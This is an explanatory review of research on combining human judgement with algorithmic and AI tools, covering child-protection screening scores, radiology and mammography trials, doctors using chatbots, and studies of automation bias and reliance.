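Cheng and Chouldechova found that senior screeners sent investigators out more often than junior ones at any given score, and relied on the score slightly less. With other recorded features held equal, each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points for a senior screener and 1.1 for a junior one. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complicated cases to senior staff, which might explain part of the gap in investigation rates. The researchers had no good measure of what later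 happened to the children, so they could not judge which group made better decisions.

Seniority may help so little because screeners rarely got the feedback that good intuition needs. According to *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023), screeners might learn of a mistake only in the rare cases where a child died.

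Of 1,494 referrals in Cheng and Chouldechova's data for which the software defaulted to an investigation, staff investigated 63% and overrode the default for the other 37%. These data can't show how many of the overrides were right.

### Did the decisions get more accurate?

Allegheny County hired two Stanford researchers, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, to evaluate the tool's effects. They reported in 2019 that the children staff chose to investigate needed further help more often than before, though the gain was modest and staff became slightly less accurate about the children they chose not to investigate. Grimon and Mills read the evaluation as showing smaller racial disparities but less clear effects on children's welfare. The evaluation compared periods before and after the launch, so other changes at the agency could account for some of the difference.

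In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared the decisions screeners made with the tool between 2016 and 2018 with what would have happened if the county had always followed the tool's score. In their first analysis, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, while the screeners were right for 46.5%, judged by the outcomes the tool predicts. This seemed to support Meehl.

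The county later sent the team data with corrected ID numbers. In Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues' (2022) *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, the tool alone was right 48.4% of the time and the screeners 50.4%. The team no longer thinks the data show which is more accurate. Because correcting the ID numbers reversed the difference, it can't support a policy either way.

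Stapleton and colleagues also object to judging screeners by how well they predict removals, the tool's target, because this is like judging a player at a game "they are not actually playing". The objection is fair, but it doesn't provide another way to assess screeners. Anyone who rejects this measure still has to say what would count as a bad decision to override the tool.

### Two studies of racial disparity

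The same research team reached a clearer result on race. Following the tool alone would have widened the gap between Black and white children, and screeners narrowed it. According to interviews in the original study, they did so by looking at the whole situation and allowing for what they saw as the tool's limitations. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that introducing the tool had reduced racial disparities. Both findings can be true, because the first compares screeners' decisions with what the tool alone would have decided, while the second compares decisions before and after the tool was introduced.

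The corrected data in Stapleton and colleagues contain both comparisons. Each percentage is the share of children investigated among referrals where staff had a choice.

| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

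Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared screeners using the tool with the tool alone, to ask whether people should stay in the decision once an agency has a tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues used other data to compare screeners with and without the tool, and asked whether an agency should bring one in at all. Screeners with the tool can have a smaller gap than either screeners without it or the tool alone.

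Each comparison has a weakness. The rule in the third row would have investigated 58% of all children, many more than screeners did, so part of its larger gap may come from the threshold the researchers chose. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the exercise purely theoretical because the tool was not designed to run without people. The exercise is still useful because a default that preselects an investigation is a step towards such a rule. Stapleton and colleagues warn that other things at the hotline changed during the years covered by the table's before-and-after comparison.

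Rittenhouse and colleagues dealt with that problem by comparing changes in the investigation rates of Black and white families, using more than 100,000 referrals from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, staff investigated referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children. The tool cut that gap by 2 points. Among referrals with the same score and similar allegations, the gap was 5.9 points, and the tool cut it by 2.7. The gap fell most, by 8.8 points, among the highest-scoring referrals, where staff investigated more white families than before. The software preselects an investigation for these referrals, so limiting discretion seems to have made treatment more equal in this group.

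This can be consistent with the finding that screeners narrow the gap. Because Black children in Pittsburgh have higher scores on average, an agency that treated families with the same score alike would remove the disparity within each score but could still investigate far more Black families overall. Which disparity to worry about depends on why the scores differ, and we can't tell that from the scores alone. If Black children's higher scores reflect greater danger, perhaps because of poverty, closing the overall gap could leave some of them unprotected. If the difference comes from a longer history of being reported and watched, following the scores would continue that extra scrutiny.

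Part of the apparent bias in those years came from the software fault. Scores were more often too high for white families and more often too low for Black families. A screener who correctly judged a Black family's situation to be more serious than its score therefore appeared in the records to be treating families with equal scores unequally. When Cheng and Chouldechova allowed for the fault, a 3.5-point gap between Black and white families with the same displayed score almost disappeared. In the 2019 data, collected after the repair, a 5.5-point gap shrank to under 1 point when they allowed for the details of each referral and for differences between months and supervisors. They acknowledge that those details can themselves reflect earlier discrimination.

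Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, who wrote the paper with Rittenhouse, disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county. They also acknowledge that they have not shown whether smaller disparities left children better off.

### A trial of the score

The Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills measured how children fared. In the county studied, teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, 4,681 children were randomly assigned to have a score like Allegheny's either shown to the team or hidden. Teams were free to ignore the score, but meeting notes show that workers looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

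The score was based on old records and left out the current allegation, because the text of incoming reports never reached the state's servers. A colleague read the whole report aloud before anyone opened the tool, so the team always had information that the model lacked.

Grimon and Mills judged the results by an index of harm built from statewide hospital records. The index combined six kinds of visit that can point to abuse or neglect, such as injuries, emergency admissions and exposure to drugs. It fell by 0.05 standard deviations when teams could see the score, and chance alone would produce a fall that large about 5 times in 100 (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom courts removed from home during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations worse than other children.

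Injury admissions fell by 21%, according to the revised paper of February 2026, compared with 29% in the earlier version. The evidence for the 21% fall is a little weaker than researchers normally require (p = 0.068). The share of children with the worst hospital records fell by 60%, a much clearer result, but the researchers had not planned to test it. They also chose how to combine the six measures after registering the trial, and a simple count of the same hospital visits gives a more doubtful result (p = 0.100). New reports to the agency and removals from home did not change detectably. A benefit looks likely, but its size is uncertain.

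Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and seeing it did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. But when teams saw the score, the children they dismissed went on to have fewer hospital visits of the worrying kinds than when teams did not see it. Investigators, who had not seen the score, visited the families that the teams had picked and found an injured child in about 11% of cases if the team had seen the score, compared with 6% if it had not.

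The score was useful, but it did not lead to more visits for high-scoring families. This may be because investigators had already visited 30% of the children with the top score within the previous year, and another visit might have added little. The score estimated how likely a bad outcome was, but the team had to decide whether an investigation would prevent one.

The meeting notes suggest how the score helped teams. Teams with the score discussed siblings and custody more often. For children with a longer history, they also used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" more often. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of adding up a family's history, so they could ask what had changed. They can't rule out that seeing any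 number on the screen would have led workers to think about the past. Group discussion may also have helped, and a screener working alone would not have that.

The trial's closest thing to a direct test of overrides is the group of children who scored 20 but whom the team dismissed anyway. Later harm to these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. A rule making investigations compulsory at the top of the scale would therefore have caught many endangered children before the tool was introduced, but far fewer once workers had the tool and could disagree with it. However, the group is small and the difference is again only marginally significant (p = 0.070).

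The law did not allow the trial to make any team follow the score, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They made assumptions that favoured the score, and under realistic ones the workers with the tool still did better, but the difference could have been due to chance. The claim that people and model together do better than the model alone rests on that estimate and is less secure than the claim that they do better than people alone. Following the score alone would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did. Seeing the score seemed to make workers investigate low-scoring Black children less often, although only 170 Black children took part.

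Meehl's argument would not need revising, because the workers had facts that the formula lacked. If a developer improves the model by adding the text of the call, that also removes part of the reason for having a person check it.

### Twelve referrals on paper

In *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, Wilkins and Benett (2025) of Cardiff University compared people and a model in the opposite situation, where neither had information the other lacked. They used 12 anonymised referrals that an English council had received in 2020. In an earlier study, 581 social workers had read the referrals and estimated the chances of later events, such as the child coming into care within six months or the mother agreeing to an assessment. Wilkins and Benett gave ChatGPT the same referrals and questions, after telling it to answer as an experienced child protection social worker.

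They graded the forecasts with the *Brier score*, which measures the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 60% for something that then happens scores 0.32, and one of 90% scores 0.02. A forecast of 50% scores 0.50 whatever happens.

ChatGPT averaged 0.42 and the social workers 0.49, hardly better than answering "50%" every time. In the published table, ChatGPT beat the social workers' average on ten referrals, matched it on one and did worse on one, although the paper's text reports that it did better on eleven. The overall difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065). The best social worker scored 0.22 and the worst 1.55. The study covered only 12 referrals from one council and its participants were volunteers, so it can't establish whether social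 workers in general do better or worse than ChatGPT. It also used ChatGPT 3.5, which is several generations old, and a current model might do better.

Even so, the result is roughly what Grove's meta-analysis would predict. When people and a machine estimate probabilities from the same text, the machine does as well or slightly better. The social workers could not ring the person who had made the referral, ask a colleague or visit the home, so they had no chance to discover a "broken leg", a decisive fact missing from the text. The form also asked what was going to happen, but Wilkins and Benett suggest that many of the social workers thought about what they would do with the referral.

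That would be a mistake in a forecasting contest, but it is part of a social worker's job. One of the referrals concerned Aadesh, an 11-year-old whose uncle was using drugs, and perhaps dealing them, in the family home. His mother was too afraid of the uncle to ask him to leave. A forecaster can estimate the chance that Aadesh will come into care within six months. His social worker has to find out whether the mother would accept help, how to get the uncle out safely and what Aadesh wants. If she does all this well, a forecast that he will come into care will turn out to be wrong.

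Unlike a weather forecast, her words also change what they describe. Once she writes that Aadesh is at risk, teachers and police officers will treat the family differently, and his mother may become more willing to talk or much less. The sentence also contains a moral judgement, since it implies that his home life is unacceptable and that somebody ought to act. Accuracy is only one of the five standards for social work decisions listed in a review that Wilkins and Benett cite. The others are consistency, good outcomes, fairness between groups and faithfulness to the profession's values. Even if a model had forecast all 12 cases perfectly, someone would still have had to decide what to do about Aadesh's uncle.

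## Combining the model's estimate with one's own

A professional who has made her own estimate and then sees a model's has to reach one decision from the two. The hope is for *complementarity*, in which the person and the model together do better than either does alone. Claims that a tool "helps doctors" usually mean only that doctors do better with it than without it. Suppose doctors working alone diagnose 70% of a set of cases correctly, a model diagnoses 90%, and doctors using the model diagnose 80%. The model has helped the doctors, but it would have diagnosed more patients correctly on its own. For complementarity, doctors using the model would have to diagnose more than 90% of the cases correctly.

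### Two estimates of one patient

The doctor called to the 71-year-old woman on the surgical ward could easily face this problem. Suppose one in ten patients who prompt such a call has sepsis. The doctor examines her, listens to the nurse and puts the chance of sepsis at 30%. A model that uses only the blood results, which the doctor hasn't opened yet, gives an estimate of 50%.

If the two estimates rest on separate evidence, the combined probability is about 79%, rather than something in between the two, such as 40%. Both estimates are well above the base rate of 10%, so the bedside signs and the blood results each point towards sepsis, and together they are stronger evidence than either is alone. Counting 10,000 imaginary patients shows where the 79% comes from.

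| | With sepsis | Without sepsis | Chance of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Bedside signs like hers | 540 | 1,260 | 30% |
| Blood results like hers | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| Both | 486 | 126 | 79% |

Blood results like hers occur in 90% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. If the same percentages hold among patients with her bedside signs, 486 patients with sepsis and 126 without it have both those signs and blood results like hers.

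The general rule uses *logits*. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p).

logit(combined) = logit(human) + logit(model) − logit(base rate)

For this patient the sum is −0.85 + 0 + 2.20 = 1.35, which converts back to 79%. The rule subtracts the base rate because both estimates already include it, and adding them counts it twice. The base rate also determines how far the model's output shifts the doctor's estimate. If half of these patients had sepsis, an output of 50% would leave the doctor's estimate at 30%.

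The rule requires both estimates to be well calibrated. They must also be independent given the truth, which means that bedside signs do not help predict blood results among patients with sepsis, or among patients without it.

Now suppose the nurse had typed all her observations into the record, and the model had used them along with the blood results. The model would then have all the doctor's information, and the right answer would be 50%. If instead the doctor had read the blood results before making her estimate, and the model had used only those results, the right answer would be her own 30%. The doctor sees "50%" on the screen in every case. To use it properly, she has to know how much the model's information overlaps with hers, and the output doesn't show this. A decisive "broken leg" fact is easier to handle because the doctor knows that the model lacks it.

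The Colorado child-protection teams had an unusually clear view of the overlap, because they knew that their score left out the new allegation.

### Radiologists and an X-ray model

Radiologists have a harder time, because they and the software look at the same picture. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how well radiologists cope with this. They gave chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford to 227 professional radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals.

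The researchers always showed the radiologists the X-ray and randomly varied whether they also showed them the model's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the model used. Some radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the model's output, so the researchers could see how it changed a radiologist's estimate for the same patient. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

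The researchers compared the radiologists with the model on AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's unaided estimate with the model's scored 0.88, so using both could improve on the model alone.

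The radiologists did not get that gain. Seeing the model's output closed about 18% of the gap between their estimates and the model's, so they paid attention to it, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

Average accuracy stayed flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the model was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when it gave an intermediate probability. People who correctly combine the model's estimate with their own may learn nothing from a vague output, but it shouldn't make them less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the two wrongly.

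Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the logit rule with a weight on each source and found that radiologists made two errors. The first, *automation neglect*, was giving the model too little weight compared with their own view. Correct use would give both sources a weight of 1, but the radiologists gave their own estimate 0.88 and the model's evidence 0.26. The second, *signal dependence neglect*, was treating the model's output as a separate opinion even though it came from the X-ray they had just read.

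These errors do not always cancel out. Discounting an opinion is sensible if it partly repeats your own, but ignoring the overlap can also push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 20% of patients, and a radiologist who notices a shadow on a patient's X-ray estimates a 60% chance that the patient has it. The model gives 35%. If she treats this as a separate opinion, it should raise her estimate, because 35% is above the base rate. But she has already counted the shadow, and if X-rays with a shadow like that usually get a much higher output, 35% is a sign that she has read too much into it and should lower her estimate. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues found, she would raise it to about 64%.

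The researchers estimated that treating the model's output and their own judgement as separate sources of evidence would lead radiologists to change their estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the output moved them 4.2 percentage points further from the specialists' verdict. In another 25.1%, the error could only make them change their estimate too little, and the output moved them 9.5 points closer. In the remaining 52.4%, they risked changing it too much, and they ended up 3.2 points further away.

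*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which uses the same data to compare the radiologists with participants in its own experiment on AI advice, also finds automation neglect. Still, 48% of the radiologists improved with the model. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reports that radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

The participants had only a short introduction to the tool, including fifty worked examples, so practice might have helped. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists whose hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to believe the software, or they may have stopped checking its findings, a danger known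 as automation bias. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too blunt a measure to show which explanation is right.

### Dividing the cases

If radiologists combine the model's estimate with their own badly, a hospital could assign each case to one or the other instead. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide X-rays between the model alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who sees the model's output, counting a radiologist's time at $10 a patient. A radiologist who sees the output was seldom the best choice. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the model should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should handle up to 51% of cases, mostly those where the model is uncertain, and usually without seeing its output.

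This conclusion depends on radiologists making the two errors. If they combined the model's estimate with their own correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the model's output. The conclusion also comes from a model published in 2019 and an analysis of one condition at a time, while a working radiologist has to look for everything on the X-ray.

Software can also combine the two estimates. The formula that reached 0.88 took the radiologist's unaided estimate as one of its inputs, and a hospital could do the same by asking for her estimate first and then calculating the result. Agarwal and colleagues leave the idea for later research because radiologists might respond strategically. For example, a radiologist who knew that the formula would lower her estimates might exaggerate them.

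Swedish researchers tested a division of work on a much larger scale in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Under standard practice, two radiologists read every woman's mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard practice or to screening in which software first scored the mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

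Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that, with AI support, radiologists' reading work fell by 44% and screening found 29% more cancers. The rate of false positives did not rise, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, which draws on the trial's announcement. Finding more cancers does not by itself show a benefit, because some would never have harmed the woman. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, therefore covered *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due.

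HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93, a difference chance could easily produce, though headlines called it a 12% cut. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse than double reading, and it did. Achieving this with 44% less reading is a substantial result when radiologists are scarce.

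A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the arrangement was more cautious than the division of work that Agarwal and colleagues calculated, and the trial provides no evidence for letting software clear women by itself. The radiologists could also see the software's scores and its marks on suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of that advice.

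Copying this in a child-protection agency would be difficult. Managers have to know that the model is reliable on a group of cases before they give those cases less attention. In breast screening, biopsies and two years of follow-up eventually show most of the mistakes. The English children's services models missed four in five of the cases that escalated, so if a council had given unflagged families less attention, most of the children who needed more would have been in those families.

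### What 106 experiments found

Radiology might be a special case, so it helps to look at how people and models combine in general. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

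In these experiments, people working with AI usually did better than people alone, as *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox* correctly explains. The paper calls this gain *augmentation* and uses *synergy* for a gain over the better of the two working alone, which was rare. Some summaries misreport the results, including one on Martech Zone, a marketing site, which says that combining people and AI is worse than either working alone.

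The average also combines two opposite patterns: adding the AI improved results on tasks that people did better than the AI, but adding people worsened results on tasks that the AI did better. This may be because people who are good at a task can also tell which outputs to ignore, while people who are worse than the AI often overrule it when it is right. Combining people and AI worked better for creating content than for making decisions, which is discouraging for screeners and doctors.

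The search for studies ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so the experiments mostly concern older kinds of model. An average across so many different tasks also can't show what will happen on a hospital ward. But the average still makes it unsafe to assume that adding a person to a good model will improve decisions.

### Doctors with chatbots

A chatbot's output is harder to combine with one's own view than a probability, because the chatbot gives a page of possible diagnoses and reasons that a doctor can't put into a formula.

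*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the final diagnosis, the evidence given for and against each possibility, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

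That last figure comes from three runs with a prompt the researchers had refined in advance, while the doctors had to write their own. GPT-4's lead over the doctors working without it could be from 2 to 30 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial can't rule out a modest benefit to doctors from using GPT-4 and did not test why those who used it failed to match the model. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first idea.

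GPT-4 is now several generations old, and other trials have found clearer benefits. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of 92 doctors by the same group of hospitals, those with GPT-4 scored about six points higher on questions about what to do next for a patient. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial, found the largest gain. Students with a chatbot chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one, none of whom got one of the cases right. These gains over unaided people don't show complementarity, because a student who copied a correct answer from the chatbot would get the same score.

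The most informative recent trial, reported in the 2026 revision of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), did compare all three. Its 100 cases came from questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, panels of specialists rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. Then 101 generalist doctors each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked.

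Doctors wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. Many doctors hardly used it. When they did, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average and often left good suggestions out of the final plan.

Wu and colleagues also calculated how the doctors' plans would have scored with all of GPT-5.4's suggestions added. The combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or GPT-5.4's answers alone. This would be complementarity, since each contained useful suggestions that the other lacked. The score deducts marks for inappropriate actions, so the combined plans would not have scored higher simply by being longer.

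Putting two lists together is a good way to fix omissions, which made up more than 80% of the errors with potential for severe harm across all the models in the study. It would not help a doctor choose between treating for sepsis and treating for a bleed.

The grading may also explain part of the doctors' shortfall. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when a plan only implied it. Many of the missing items were patient advice or follow-up, which a busy doctor may not have thought to write down. No patient received any of these plans, so the study can't show how many of the missing items would have mattered.

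### The case for the model alone

Results like these have persuaded some people that looking for a good combination is a mistake. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and former White House health adviser, argues with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it will also be better than doctors and AI together. A doctor who checks its work would then be "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", as quoted by Medical Economics. They expect this to apply to taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by guidelines and managing chronic disease.

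The argument is serious because, as models improve, doctors have fewer errors to catch, and hospitals can give the models more of the record, which leaves doctors with less information of their own to add. The radiology experiment suggests that even experts with useful extra information can fail to benefit from it. The essay also relies on Vaccaro's meta-analysis and on the 92% and 76% figures from the Goh trial. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for clinicians, lists further evidence. For example, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for doctors on a subset of them.

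Epocrates also notes that one of the four authors runs an AI clinic company and another has invested in it and in OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, though they don't make the argument wrong. The meta-analysis covers experiments in which people received a model's output and could use it however they liked, so it doesn't show that every way of combining human and model judgement must fail. The X-ray model was better than most radiologists, and a formula that combined its estimates with theirs was better still. GPT-5.4 would also have gained from the doctors' additions. The essay makes an exception for radiology as the field where people and AI work best together, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that radiologists should usually work apart from the model.

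Some of the replies have been weak. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Many people would not, but their preference isn't evidence of which option is safer.

Tests based on written cases leave out much of a doctor's work. Goh and colleagues warn against using their 92% result to justify diagnosis without doctors, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in the cases. Gathering those facts can involve asking a patient about her pain, noticing that her answer is vague and asking again, and the tests don't measure whether a model can do this.

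Researchers have begun to test models on less tidy cases. A 2026 study in *Science* gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of 76 real emergency patients. Using only the triage notes, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for a physician. This answers the complaint about polished cases but not the one about gathering information, because the model still worked from notes that staff had written. The researchers stress that it used text alone, whereas clinicians also rely on images, sounds and nonverbal cues, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Peter Brodeur, one of the researchers, said in Digital Health Insights' *AI vs. physicians* (2026) that they were "in no way" claiming AI is ready to replace physicians.

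The reply about gathering information may not hold for long. According to Epocrates, Google's AMIE system has already held 159 simulated consultations, choosing appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for primary care doctors. Simulated patients are easier than real ones, who forget things, contradict themselves or don't mention their drinking. Epocrates describes the exchange of information between model and user as a known point of failure. Almost all the evidence for AI alone comes from written or simulated cases, though a trial with real patients could change that.

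If the reply holds, it is a good reason to keep skilled people at the bedside, but it does not show that they should also make the final decision. The nurse who said that the woman on the surgical ward "isn't right" had noticed something that was not in the record, and a model can't use it until somebody enters it. A nurse could enter what she has seen and leave the estimate to the model. Whether that would work depends on how much of what she noticed she can put into words.

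## Following wrong output and losing skill

Hospitals and child-protection agencies often leave the final decision to a person so that she can catch the model's mistakes. To do that, she has to tell wrong outputs from right ones while getting through the rest of her work. She also has to stay good enough at the task to disagree with the model, which may get harder once it has been doing part of the task for years.

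### Reliance and trust

*Reliance* is how far a person's final decision follows the output. *Over-reliance* means following an output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting one that is right, as radiologists may do when they give a good model's estimates too little weight. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output, including the absence of a warning, without enough checking. For example, a radiologist may report a harmless shadow because the software marked it, or pass a scan because the software marked nothing on it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns about automation bias and its opposite, a reluctance to accept information from an algorithm.

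Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance means acting on another party's advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to that party. A doctor may distrust a sepsis model and still follow its alerts because overriding one requires typing a reason. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers to a questionnaire about relying on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in what people did. A hospital that asks its staff whether they trust a tool will therefore not learn much about how they use it.

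### Measuring reliance

Counting how often staff follow a tool isn't enough either, because following is good only when the output is right. Researchers therefore record a person's first decision, then show her the advice, then record her final decision. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures based on this sequence:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of initially wrong decisions that the person corrects after getting right advice.
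- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of initially right decisions that she keeps after getting wrong advice.

Suppose a doctor judges whether each of 200 scans shows a blood clot, first alone and then with a model's advice. The counts below are invented.

| First decision | Model's advice | Scans | Final decision agrees with model | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 140 | 140 | 140 |
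| Wrong | Right | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All | | 200 | 177 | 157 |

She was right on 160 scans alone and on 157 with the model's help. Her first decision matched the model's advice on 150 scans, so only the other 50 show how she handles a disagreement. On those 50, she corrected 12 of her 30 errors, a relative AI reliance of 40%, and kept 5 of her 20 right answers, a relative self-reliance of 25%. That left her with 17 right answers, while tossing a coin to choose between her answer and the model's would have given her about 25. A manager who looked only at overall agreement might still conclude that she follows a good tool about as often as she should, because she ended up agreeing with the model on 177 scans (89%) and the model was right on 170 (85%).

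Researchers need to measure both how often people accept correct advice and how often they resist wrong advice, because a change that makes people more willing to follow advice can raise the first and lower the second. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for instance, explanations that included examples led people to accept more of the correct advice but resist less of the wrong advice.

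The necessary records seldom exist outside experiments. The radiologists using the clot software had not written down a first decision, so their falling rejection rate is hard to interpret. The Danish caseworkers rated each child before and after seeing the model's score, but nobody established which ratings were right. Asking for a first decision may also change how people treat the advice, so an experiment can measure behaviour that would not occur on an ordinary ward. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds limited research on whether they are valid across fields.

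### When the advice is wrong

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a grade for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the product. They made the first ten suggestions correct, so that the radiologists would trust it, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

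| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists read the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong most of the time. The result is still relevant despite AI's progress since 2023, because the experiment tested radiologists rather than a particular model. However, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The drop in the table is also measured from performance with right suggestions, which probably helped some radiologists, so it is likely to be larger than a drop measured from unaided performance.

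A later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readers with and without AI. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. In some scans, the AI had wrongly marked a normal variation in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The experienced readers may have kept to their own judgement because the AI marked a spot they could inspect, while a BI-RADS grade applies to the whole mammogram. But with so few readers, the difference between the two experiments could easily be due to who took part.

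Screening readers can also miss cancers they would have found alone when the software fails to mark them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. The researchers had deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

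*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. They tested whether doctors are protected from a chatbot's errors when they can choose when to consult it and can read its reasons. The 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and their usual reference sources as they saw fit. Half of them got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases.

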